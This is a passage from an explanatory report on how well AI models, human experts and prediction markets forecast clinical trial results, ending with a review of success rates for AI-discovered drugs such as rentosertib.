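Fezzi then used 136 trials whose registry status became final only after GPT-5.5's training data ended on December 1, 2025. The AUCs dropped sharply:

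| Model | Earlier trials | Trials resolved from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Conventional statistical model | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Both columns leave out the enrollment figure. On the newer trials, Gemini and DeepSeek were not clearly better than guessing.

The drop may not be entirely due to memory, since the newer trials could have been harder to predict. Claude's training data ran to June 2026, so it could have seen outcomes that GPT-5.5 could not. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been largest on the 93 trials resolved after GPT-5.5's training data ended but before Claude's did. It was only 0.01 on those trials, compared with 0.24 on the 43 trials resolved after both models' training data ended. Only nine of those 43 trials stopped early,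 so the 0.24 is probably partly luck, but Claude still seems to have some ability to judge a trial's design.

This ability is also less useful than it sounds because the models predicted whether trials would be completed, and a completed trial can still show that the drug doesn't work. The reported reason for stopping was lack of efficacy or futility in only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset, and trouble recruiting patients in 28%. When Fezzi counted only efficacy stops as failures, all four models ranked trials better than the conventional model did. But until Fezzi recalibrated their stated probabilities, these scored worse than a forecast that gave every trial the same probability.

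*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on predicting whether treatments worked. It used two sets of questions from randomized drug trials that had no public results before a chosen date, January 31, 2025 for one set and August 31, 2025 for the other. To check that results weren't public, the team used AI systems to search for earlier mentions, including in company accounts and blog posts. They then reviewed 50 trials by hand and found one doubtful case, in which the lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn in 2024.

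An "endpoint" question asked whether a trial would meet a given endpoint. A "superiority" question asked whether the treatment would do significantly better than the comparison on a particular measure. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on yes cases and its accuracy on no cases, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Endpoint, January set | Endpoint, August set | Superiority, January set | Superiority, August set |
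|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 72% | 66% | 64% | 62% |
| Simple neural network | 72% | 68% | 58% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 70% | 59% | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 58% | 71% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 58% | 69% | 74% |

The first two rows show conventional models trained on 7,292 older trials. On the August set, they did better than the language models on endpoint questions and worse on superiority questions. Giving a language model the results of about 15 similar past trials usually helped a little. Letting o3-mini search the web cost more than $1,000 and had mixed results. These language models are at least about a year old, so current ones may score higher.

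Claude Opus 4.5's endpoint score was 22 points lower on the August set than on the January set, probably mostly because the August questions were harder for language models. Wang and colleagues present the model as an example of contamination, because its training data ran to August 2025 and could have included results in the January set. But GPT-5's score fell by 19 points, and they didn't identify its January score as contaminated. Memorized results therefore seem to explain at most a few points of Claude's drop.

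### Forecasts made before the result

Dated questions reduce the problem, but the surest remedy is to record a forecast before the result exists and make it impossible to change. Drug companies and AI firms have begun to do this. Formation Bio's *Introducing Delphi* describes a system the company uses to decide which drugs to acquire. Several AI agents collect evidence on the target, the drug, the genetics and past trials, and another agent combines this evidence into a probability that the trial will meet its primary endpoint. The company time-stamps each forecast and can't alter it afterwards. If new evidence arrives, it adds a new forecast alongside the old one.

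Formation Bio reports that Delphi correctly predicted Phase 2 success for abdakibart, an antibody for the skin disease hidradenitis suppurativa. It also describes a trial where Delphi found evidence for a good result but gave too much weight to the sceptical consensus. The company doesn't give a score for all its resolved forecasts, and a few chosen examples can't show how often such forecasts are right, even if time stamps show that they were made before the results.

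In July, before the results were out, BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, sent Reuters its analyses of several high-profile trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies*, a Reuters story from October 2026. By October it had been right on five out of six. It correctly predicted that del-desiran, Novartis's drug for a form of muscular dystrophy, would fail, although Novartis's chief executive had forecast peak sales of $5 billion a year. It was also right about a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck, which succeeded, and about ziltivekimab, a heart drug from Novo Nordisk, which failed its first trial.

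This is a better test than most, because the company couldn't quietly drop a bad forecast after sharing it. But someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right 11% of the time. One of the correct forecasts predicted a "weak clinical benefit" from AstraZeneca and Ionis's heart drug Wainua, and that is harder to score than a forecast that a trial will miss its primary endpoint. If the forecasts had included probabilities and clear resolution criteria, the same six trials would have provided more information, though still not much.

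Another team tried to predict the size of a drug's effect. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) describes a simulation of VESALIUS-CV, a large trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab. The researchers trained a model on patient records and drug information, then used it to create virtual groups of patients with and without the drug. The model predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78, and the trial's actual result was 0.75. A hazard ratio of 0.78 means that patients on the drug have major heart problems or strokes at 78% of the rate of those on placebo.

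The prediction was close, but evolocumab was an easy case. FOURIER, an earlier large trial of the same drug, had found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke in 2017, and repeating that number would have been almost as accurate. The researchers' paper also appeared in August 2026, after the trial had reported, so the strength of the test depends on the evidence that they had fixed the model beforehand. On 22 past cardiovascular trials, whose results were already known, the model was right in 79% of the cases where it predicted success, and it predicted 89% of the trials that succeeded. The kidney drug would be a much harder test because it has a new target and no earlier trial to copy.

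### AI's record on other questions

AI systems have become far better at forecasting in general. In 2024 they were behind good human forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects that year's scores on ForecastBench, a test with questions about current events. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the general public 0.121, and the best language model 0.136, or 0.122 if it could see the crowd's forecast.

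A language model on its own still forecasts only slightly better than the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against about 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate. Newer Claude models were no more accurate than older ones. The models couldn't search for news or look up past cases, which is most of what a human forecaster does.

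Systems that can search do much better. Companies build software that makes a language model plan its research, send out several agents and combine their findings. Metaculus estimated in 2025 that this software added the equivalent of about nine months of progress in the underlying models, as Astral Codex Ten reported in July 2026. Adding those nine months to the trend put the best AI systems at about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for its top professional forecasters.

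People and AI systems looked even more evenly matched when they competed directly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest of about 50 questions open to both, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third. Luck plays a large part in such contests, and Astral Codex Ten judged the best humans and the best AI systems too close to tell apart. Its best guess was that AI was very slightly ahead in finance and humans were very slightly ahead in everything else.

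The Metaculus results do not show that AI can predict trials as well as the best humans can, or that the best humans predict them very well. Most of the Metaculus questions concern elections, conflicts, markets and other public events that resolve within months. Reading widely and updating quickly help a lot with these questions, and software does both easily. For the kidney drug, reading helps up to a point, because the literature includes genetic evidence and earlier trials of similar drugs. But the answer to whether blocking the protein slows the disease in patients may not be written down anywhere.

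The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, expect AI to forecast geopolitical events only slightly better than trained humans. They think chance limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that humans have almost reached that limit. The near tie between AI and human forecasters doesn't show whether they are right, because AI may still go on to surpass humans. For drug trials, a formula based on past success rates easily beat the oncologists, which suggests that human specialists are not close to any such limit.

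There is still a limit to how much a forecaster can improve on the base rate, and it may be lower than people expect. Suppose half of all Phase 2 drugs had a 10% chance of advancing and the other half had 48%, for an average of 29%. Always forecasting 29% would give a Brier score of 0.206, while a forecaster who knew each drug's true chance would score 0.170. That is an improvement of only 0.036, so a good trial forecaster may look barely better than the base rate. Detecting a difference that small takes hundreds of trials, far more than BioinvestGPT's six or Insilico's published forecasts.

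Wang and colleagues designed CT Open to collect forecasts on this scale. Four times a year, anyone can submit predictions on trials that haven't reported results, using any method, including web search. The deadline for the first live round was May 31, 2026. Entries from the AI systems that rival top human forecasters on Metaculus would show whether the systems' skill extends to medicine, especially if doctors and the conventional models answered the same questions.

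## Prediction markets on drug trials and approvals

Prediction markets also record forecasts before a result exists, and traders lose money when they are wrong. In July 2026 the US prediction market Kalshi began a pilot with contracts on late-stage drug trials and FDA decisions. Kalshi does not appear to have published accuracy scores for these contracts, so the best evidence on how accurate they might be comes from biotech share prices and from markets on whether published experiments would replicate. Both contained useful information, but the replication markets did little better than surveys of the same traders. Markets are least reliable on events years away, because traders must tie up their money until the contract settles.

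### What traders can buy

Kalshi launched 13 biotech contracts, according to Semafor's *Kalshi bets on Wall Street* (2026). Those on approvals are ordinary $1 contracts, according to Benzinga's *Kalshi Will Let Traders Bet on FDA Drug Approvals* (2026). Kalshi's partner is AppliedXL, which uses AI to monitor public records. Integrity Research's *AppliedXL Partners with Kalshi to Launch Biotech Prediction Markets Pilot* (2026) names two of the first contracts. One is on the Phase 3 trial of AR1001, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, and the other is on FDA approval of anito-cel, a cell therapy for multiple myeloma from Gilead and Arcellx.

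Each contract names the public document that will settle it. According to Steptoe's *Prediction Markets Meet Pharma*, that document may be an FDA approval letter, the record of an advisory committee's vote, or a primary endpoint registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. Before trading begins, AppliedXL writes the rules for interpreting the document. It later analyzes whether the event has happened, but Kalshi makes the final decision.

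An approval letter leaves little doubt about whether a drug was approved, but a trial's outcome is harder to judge. The registry entry sets out what the trial has to show, and somebody still has to compare the results with it. If the kidney drug's trial had two primary endpoints and met only one, the market's rules would need to specify whether that counts as success. AppliedXL, which helps interpret the contracts, also sells investors its own estimates of drugs' chances, so some of its clients may have money on those contracts.

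Kalshi lists a trial only after it has stopped enrolling patients, so that the price can't affect who joins. It makes traders verify where they work, and bars the sponsor's employees and the trial's patients from trading. This caution means the pilot leaves out the trials on which new information would be most useful. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, points out that late-stage programs tend to be well funded and closely followed already. Kalshi plans to add earlier trials once it has tested its settlement rules on them, and small companies' drugs once it can watch for manipulation well enough.

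The most useful market for the kidney drug would be on Phase 2, where most drugs fail. Endpoint Arena, a start-up, lists Phase 2 trials but uses only play money. Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech* reports that the company's AI model sets the opening odds from public information and users then trade. Until many people have traded, the price is mostly the model's forecast, though it looks like a crowd's.

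Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, listed drug approvals before Kalshi's pilot. Struct's *Will the FDA approve aficamten NDA* describes a contract on a drug for a heart muscle disease that would pay out if the FDA granted full or conditional approval by July 31, 2025. Struct's *Will the FDA approve sepiapterin NDA* shows the same deadline for a drug for a metabolic disorder. The FDA approved sepiapterin three days before the deadline and aficamten in December, nearly five months after it, so only the sepiapterin contract could pay out. The price of such a contract is a forecast of the FDA's timing as well as its decision, and anyone who read it as the chance of ever winning approval would have been too pessimistic about aficamten.

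### Trading volume and regulation

Very little money has gone into these contracts:

| Contracts | Period | Amount traded | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, sepiapterin | 2025 | $7,000 | 20 |
| Polymarket, aficamten | 2025 | $8,000 | 38 |
| Polymarket, a ketamine product | 2025 | $12,000 | 49 |
| Polymarket, all tagged "medicine" | Up to April 2026 | $40,500 | 330 |
| Polymarket, all tagged "drug" | Up to April 2026 | $1.44 million | 2,270 |

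The ketamine figures come from Struct's *FDA approves PharmaTher Holdings ketamine by August 31*, and the totals come from Struct's *Medicine Markets* and *Drug Markets*. The "drug" tag covers more than approvals of individual medicines, so $1.44 million overstates the interest in those approvals.

When Fierce Biotech reported on Kalshi's biotech contracts in spring 2026, traders had less than $50,000 on all of them combined. By comparison, trading on all federally registered US prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025. Fenwick's *Prediction Markets Are Creating a New Insider Trading Frontier*, a law firm's briefing for drug companies, says trading volume "climbed quickly" after platforms began listing contracts on Phase 3 trials and approvals, but gives no figure.

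Kalshi can offer these contracts across the United States because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures trading, regulates it as an exchange. The agency can ban contracts that involve unlawful acts, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Drug trials are not on the list, although the agency can add activities it considers similar. In June 2026 it proposed new rules for these decisions in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Among other things, the proposal would have the agency weigh how much useful information a contract produces against the threat to the market's integrity.

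The CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts involving enumerated activities on December 4, but its press release did not describe the provisions (Newsroom America, 2026, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*). Another new rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should make it easier to identify a trader who works for a laboratory involved in a drug trial.

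It is less certain whether individual states can restrict these markets. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes a further proposal, from October, to write the agency's claim of exclusive authority into its rules. CFTC chair Mike Selig has spoken in favor of medical contracts, so a federal ban looks unlikely while he leads the agency.

### Evidence on accuracy

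In August, Kalshi and AppliedXL were still studying how the pilot had performed. Even a perfect record on the first 13 contracts would be weak evidence of forecasting skill, especially if most of them concerned approvals. In BIO's data, regulators approved 90.6% of the drugs that companies submitted. If all 13 contracts were on such drugs and had no deadline, there would be a 28% chance that every drug won approval (0.906¹³). A market that had priced them all at 95 cents would then have an excellent Brier score of 0.0025, even though it gave every drug the same odds. Always forecasting 91% would score about 0.085 on average, which is the baseline the market should beat.

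The CFTC's proposal cites better evidence from economics. Federal Reserve researchers studied Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics and concluded that prices may reflect the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional financial contracts do. But traders can learn from each monthly release of a statistic such as inflation, while the kidney drug will have only one Phase 3 result.

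Share prices offer a much longer record. Suppose the company developing the kidney drug has no other products, and investors expect its shares to be worth $35 if the trial succeeds and $10 if it fails. If the shares now cost $20, the implied chance of success is

(20 − 10) / (35 − 10) = 40%

Nobody knows in advance that the shares will trade at $35 after a success or $10 after a failure. If investors actually expect $45 after a success, the same $20 price implies a 29% chance of success. A contract that pays $1 after a success and nothing after a failure avoids this problem because both payoffs are known. One trial may also hardly move the share price of a large company with dozens of products.

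Researchers can still check whether share prices moved in the right direction before the news. Rothenstein and colleagues (2011), in *Company Stock Prices Before and After Public Announcements Related to Oncology Drugs*, studied 59 Phase 3 cancer trials. Over the 120 trading days before the announcement, shares rose by an average of 13.7% at companies whose trials succeeded and fell by 0.7% at companies whose trials failed. The difference could be due to chance, shrewd analysis, or leaks.

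The total value of the company was a much better guide. Feuerstein and Ratain's (2011) *Oncology Micro-Cap Stocks* examined the same trials and found that none of the 21 at companies worth less than $300 million had succeeded, compared with 21 of 27 at companies worth more than $1 billion. Investors' doubts about the small companies' drugs probably explain part of this gap. Another part has nothing to do with forecasting, because large companies can afford to pick better drugs and often test medicines that already work in another cancer. Either way, a forecaster could have used these values for free. According to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'*, a Kalshi spokesman told NPR that the stock market "doesn't give any valuable information to researchers", a claim that goes too far.

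The closest test of markets on scientific results comes from replication projects, in which teams repeat published experiments. Before the results came in, organizers gave researchers small sums to trade in contracts that paid out if a finding replicated. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. About half of the findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

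The researchers had also answered a survey before trading, and their average answers predicted the results almost as well as the prices did (a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.58 for prices). So the information came mostly from asking many informed people, and trading added little. Prices could also be too high overall. In the economics project they averaged about 75 cents, implying that about 75% of the experiments would replicate, but 11 of the 18 (61%) did.

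Drug trials may be harder for traders to predict than replications. In the replication projects, findings with weak statistical support were less likely to hold up, and traders could see that support in the original paper. Phase 2 results give traders a similar clue about a Phase 3 trial, but before Phase 2 they usually have only animal experiments and genetics. The cancer researchers gave mouse experiments a 75% chance of replicating, but none of the five with results did, which suggests how badly a crowd can do with that kind of evidence. A market would not have helped them much unless some traders had known better.

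### Inside information

Many people know something about a trial before the public does. David Tsai, who runs trials at the biotech company Scribe Therapeutics, told PharmaVoice that a typical multicenter study involves "easily over 100 people". They include staff at hospitals, laboratories, couriers and manufacturers, most of whom don't work for the sponsor. Kalshi can use employment checks to catch a Gilead employee who bets on a Gilead drug, but a contractor's statistician or a relative of that statistician is much harder to identify.

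Similar cases have arisen in other markets. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making about $1.2 million on Polymarket from confidential data on what people had searched for. In August, according to PharmaVoice, the CFTC ordered a White House teleprompter operator to give up $107,539 in profits from bets on words in the president's speeches. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) reports that longshot bets in Polymarket's military markets won 52% of the time. Longshots should lose more often than they win, so some of those traders probably had inside information.

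US law forbids trading on private information in these markets only if the trader obtained it by deception or had a duty to keep it confidential. *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CFTC's enforcement staff repeated this rule in an advisory after Kalshi had disciplined two traders. Most people who handle trial data have such a duty, so the difficulty is catching those who break it.

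Informed traders make prices more accurate, but too late to be of much use. If someone who had seen the kidney drug's results pushed the price to 95 cents a week before the announcement, health planners would gain only a week's notice. Other traders would lose money, and if this happened often, they would stop trading. Prices would then reflect less information during the years when a forecast could have helped.

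Kalshi replies that insider trading is far more profitable in the stock market. Prosecutors said that one hedge fund made profits and avoided losses of about $275 million by trading on confidential results from an Alzheimer's trial. Nobody could make a thousandth of that in a market with $50,000 in it. The comparison is weaker for drugs owned by private companies. These companies have no publicly traded shares, so there was no easy way to profit from their secrets before these contracts existed. Fenwick warns that they may not yet have systems to teach staff about insider trading and to police it.

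### Manipulation and deterred patients

A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. In the simple model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Suppose traders with a total of $8,000, about the amount traded on aficamten, think a trial has a 60% chance of success. Someone who bet another $8,000 on failure would cut the price from 60 cents to 30. If the 60% estimate were right, the manipulator would lose about $3,400 on average. But a short seller (an investor who profits when shares fall) with a $1 million position would make $10,000 if the company's shares fell 1% on news of the lower price.

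If a manipulator pushes the price of a contract worth 60 cents down to 30, other traders can profit by buying it, which pushes the price back up. This correction works only if enough traders are paying attention. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money platform. The effects on prices faded but were still visible 60 days later, and prices were harder to move in markets with more traders. That supports Kalshi's decision to leave out small companies' drugs for now, since those markets would probably have the least trading and a single trial matters most to such companies.

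A misleading price could also harm the trial itself. In *Clinical Trial Prediction Markets*, Windisch imagines a hospital where the first five patients in a trial all do badly. Staff there bet against the drug, the price falls, and patients elsewhere take this as evidence that the drug doesn't work and decide not to join. But five bad outcomes at one hospital are weak evidence against a drug. If 40% of patients respond to a drug, the chance that the first five at a given hospital all fail to respond is 0.6⁵, or 8%. In a trial with 30 hospitals, there is a 91% chance that this happens in at least one.

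Small companies have the most to lose if prediction markets deter patients from joining trials. Melinda Chu, a physician who has coordinated trials, gave Fierce Biotech the example of a company that needs 20 patients to unlock its next round of funding and enrolls only 16 because of a prediction market. Michael Fischer, who runs Endpoint Arena, replies that patients should know a trial's chance of success before they join. Patients might reasonably want to know that chance, but they can't learn it from a price moved by one hospital's staff or by a short seller.

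Windisch, a radiation oncology researcher, proposes forbidding bets on a trial while it is recruiting and requiring platforms to check traders' identities, rather than banning these markets. He thinks markets could then be useful, for example by collecting expert opinion on whether a cancer drug that delays tumor growth in early results will also extend patients' lives.

Kalshi's pilot follows both of these rules, which largely resolve the worry about recruitment. They also weaken one of Kalshi's arguments for the markets. A white paper that the company sponsored says public probabilities would help patients learn which trials are most promising, but patients can no longer join a trial by the time Kalshi lists it.

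### Bias while a trial is running

When enrollment closes, the kidney drug's last patient would still have two years of treatment and measurements ahead. If the price halved during that time, some patients might drop out or stop taking their tablets. Windisch mentions this danger, but the rule against betting during recruitment doesn't remove it. Listing a trial only after the last patient's final visit would remove it. Traders would then have only the weeks or months before the announcement, which is still long enough to record and score forecasts.

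Staff could also tamper with the treatment. Tsai told NPR that a pharmacist who had bet on the result could change the speed of an infusion or a drug's storage temperature. In a blinded trial, where staff don't know who is getting the drug, making it look useless would be easier than making it look good, because spoiling every infusion would weaken the drug without affecting the placebo.

However, one person could rarely change the result. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect, and the pharmacist treats 5% of the patients and wipes out the effect in all of them, the average effect falls by 5% and the chance of success drops to about 76%. A bettor would have to commit a serious crime to gain this small advantage of four percentage points. The sabotage would still be terrible for those patients, and the advantage could tempt someone if the market grew large enough.

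Some opponents would object even if the trials were perfectly safe. Joshua Pederson, whose 12-year-old son is in a cancer trial, told NPR that people should not be hoping an experimental medicine fails so that they can make money. Kalshi replies that short sellers already do this on a much larger scale, and says it won't list trials in which every participant is a minor. Selig, the CFTC chair, has suggested that patients could use the contracts to protect against future medical costs. A patient would buy a contract that pays if the drug fails. These markets hold so little money that the protection would be tiny.

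### Contracts that settle years from now

For events several years away, prices can be wrong even when every trader knows the true probability. Suppose the kidney drug has a 50% chance of approval within four years, and a contract will pay $1 at the end of the four years if it succeeds. The average payout is 50 cents. But if money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, 43 cents invested today will also grow to 50 cents, because

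0.50 / 1.04⁴ = 0.43

So a trader who cares only about the average return should pay no more than 43 cents.

The price won't necessarily be 43 cents, because somebody has to take the other side by buying a contract that pays $1 if the drug is *not* approved. That contract also has a 50% chance of paying, so it is also worth 43 cents. The exchange needs a full dollar from the two buyers to cover the payout, but together they will offer only 86 cents. If everyone agrees that the chance is 50%, no one trades. An existing price between 43 and 57 cents can stay there, because nobody can earn more than 4% a year by correcting it.

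The problem is worse for unlikely events. Suppose a drug has a 5% chance of approval within four years, but the price is 15 cents. A trader who knows this can bet against approval for 85 cents and collect 95 cents on average, a gain of 12% over four years. That is 2.8% a year, less than the 4% available elsewhere, so the trader has no financial incentive to correct the price. The table shows the range of prices that would persist for this reason, ignoring fees.

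| Time until the contract settles | True chance of 50% | True chance of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48 to 52 cents | 5 to 9 cents |
| 4 years | 43 to 57 cents | 4 to 19 cents |
| 10 years | 34 to 66 cents | 3 to 36 cents |

The range narrows as the settlement date approaches, but a ten-year contract on a drug with a 5% chance could trade at 30 cents for about two years before anyone could profit from correcting the price. Prices for unlikely events mostly err upward, so a market on distant breakthroughs will tend to overstate their chances if enthusiasts trade first. Traders can sell before the contract settles, but they profit from this only if other people change their minds by then.

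Interest can remove the distortion, provided that the exchange pays it on money tied up in contracts and not just on idle cash. If the exchange pays the full 4% on the current value of a contract, holding one costs nothing compared with investing elsewhere, and a contract with a 50% chance is worth 50 cents however far away the event is. At 3%, traders lose only the difference. The four-year contract is then worth

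0.50 × (1.03 / 1.04)⁴ = 0.48

and the range of persistent prices shrinks from 43–57 cents to 48–52, the same as for a one-year contract without interest. Interest on idle cash alone would make matters worse, since it gives traders another reason not to buy.

In 2024 Kalshi began paying interest on open contracts as well as cash, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a similar payment for some long-dated contracts. When reading the price of a long-dated contract, it helps to check whether the interest rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere. Even with full interest, traders have to trust that the exchange will still exist in ten years, and they can't use the money for a better bet in the meantime. These problems would affect a contract on the kidney drug's Phase 2 result next year much less than one on its approval by 2034.

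## How AI-discovered drugs have fared in clinical trials

By December 2026, no regulator had approved a drug for which AI found both the target and the molecule. China had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 pill whose developers used AI to choose among candidate molecules. The FDA was reviewing zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill found using physics simulation and machine learning. AI-discovered drugs have passed Phase 1 unusually often, but the best-known count included only ten with Phase 2 results, four of which succeeded. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI improves success in Phase 2, where most drugs fail.

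### What counts as AI-discovered

Drug developers must find a protein to target and a molecule that acts on it. The company behind the kidney drug described earlier used AI only to find the protein. Insilico Medicine used AI for both steps when it developed rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK by analyzing molecular data from patients' tissue. A second system then designed molecules to block TNIK. One part of that system proposed structures, another checked whether they resembled real drug molecules, and the software rewarded proposals that had the properties the chemists wanted.

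Zasocitinib is harder to classify. It blocks TYK2, a protein that drug companies already knew was important in psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug using physics simulations, which calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to the protein based on the forces between atoms. These calculations are slow, so Nimbus combined them with machine learning, which uses patterns in examples to estimate results for many more molecules. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way. Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for zasocitinib, which the company identified in 2020.

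AI can also find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, researchers at the British company BenevolentAI searched for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA approved it for hospitalized COVID-19 patients in May 2022. Few people call baricitinib an AI-discovered drug, because the molecule already existed, but the best-known study of success rates does count repurposed drugs. Whether regulators have approved an AI-discovered drug therefore depends on what AI has to have done:

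| What AI did | Example | Approved by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib, for lung scarring | No, in Phase 3 |
| Improved an antibody for a known target | GB-0895, for severe asthma | No, in Phase 3 |
| Helped physics simulations find a molecule for a known target | Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | No, US decision due in March 2027 |
| Chose which candidate molecules to make and test | Mprosevir, for COVID-19 | Yes, conditionally, in China |
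| Found a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | Yes, in the US |

The FDA doesn't classify drugs by whether AI helped discover them (IntuitionLabs, *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, 2026), so official records don't settle which drugs count as AI-discovered. A useful test is to ask what the company would have had without AI. Insilico would probably have had neither its target nor its molecule. Mprosevir's developers would probably have found the same molecule later, since it was already among the candidates from their laboratory screen.

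### Success rates in Phase 1 and Phase 2

The best-known success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, the count included small molecules, antibodies and other biological drugs, vaccines, repurposed drugs, and any compound aimed at a target that AI had found. About half of the trials were in cancer.

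Only 24 compounds had Phase 1 results, and 10 had Phase 2 results. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each success rate, calculated from these counts. It also gives BIO's rate for all drugs from 2011 to 2020.

| | Succeeded | Rate | 95% interval | All drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | 29% |

The Phase 2 result is very weak evidence about whether AI improves a drug's chance of success. If AI made no difference and each of the ten drugs had the usual 29% chance, four or more would still succeed about a third of the time. The true rate for AI-discovered drugs could also be twice the usual one.

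Luck is a poor explanation for the Phase 1 result. If each drug had a 52% chance of success, 21 or more of the 24 would succeed about once in 3,500 tries. Even at the higher Phase 1 success rate that Wong, Siah and Lo found, about two-thirds, this would happen only 2% of the time. So either the AI-discovered drugs were better suited to Phase 1 or the comparison is unfair.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that the AI-discovered drugs were better. Success in Phase 1 depends mainly on the molecule, including how the body absorbs and clears it, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules with suitable properties. Success in Phase 2 depends more on the target. If AI doesn't yet help researchers choose targets more reliably, the Phase 2 success rate should stay near its historical level, as it seems to have done.

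Familiar targets could produce the same high Phase 1 success rate even if the molecules were no better. When other companies have tested drugs against a protein in people, developers know roughly how safe it is to block, so a new molecule for that protein is less likely to cause unexpected safety problems. Repurposed drugs have an even greater advantage because earlier trials have shown that people can tolerate them. This explanation also makes the Phase 2 result less impressive, since familiar targets should raise success there too.

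Selective reporting by companies may also have raised the Phase 1 success rate. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that many of the outcomes came from company announcements instead of independent registries, and that companies used the AI label in different ways. A company can announce a successful Phase 1 trial and say nothing about a drug it has dropped. Eight unreported failures would lower the rate from 21 of 24 to 21 of 32, or 66%, which is about what Wong, Siah and Lo found. Sixteen would lower it to BIO's rate. Some failures could have gone unnoticed among the 51 of 75 compounds without a Phase 1 result.

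Success rates also depend on how success is defined. In BIO's data, a safe drug that a company drops for commercial reasons counts as a failure. A study that counts the same drug as a success because the trial went well will report a higher rate. A fairer comparison would apply one definition to AI-discovered drugs and to other drugs from similar companies, matched by how familiar their targets were. Without such a comparison, the Phase 1 figure is reasonable evidence that AI companies can produce molecules fit for human testing, but weak evidence that AI has raised the success rate from 52% to 87.5%.

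A newer, larger count shows that the field has grown, but it doesn't narrow down the success rate. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, reports that an analysis presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology found 117 AI-discovered drugs at 63 companies. Sixty had come through Phase 1 and eight through Phase 2, but calculating success rates also requires knowing how many drugs had failed and how many were still in trials. If the other 57 drugs had all failed in Phase 1, the Phase 1 success rate would be 51%, and if they were all still being tested, it would be 100%. By the same reasoning, the Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 13% (8 of 60) to 100%.

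### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI drug discovery, because AI found both its target, TNIK, and its molecule. A lead investigator says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis, so the drug's trial results can't be explained by a familiar target.

In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 21 Chinese hospitals (*Redefining drug discovery*) took either the drug, on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo for 12 weeks. The primary endpoint was safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with placebo. The encouraging result was that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo (AIAIAI.FYI).

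These averages come from only 18 patients on the highest dose and 17 on placebo. Xu and colleagues, who published the trial in Nature Medicine in 2025, reported 95% intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. The difference between the two groups is 119 mL, and combining the intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250 mL, which is compatible with a large benefit and, barely, with none. The highest dose was also one of three tested, and the best result from three small groups tends to overstate the true effect.

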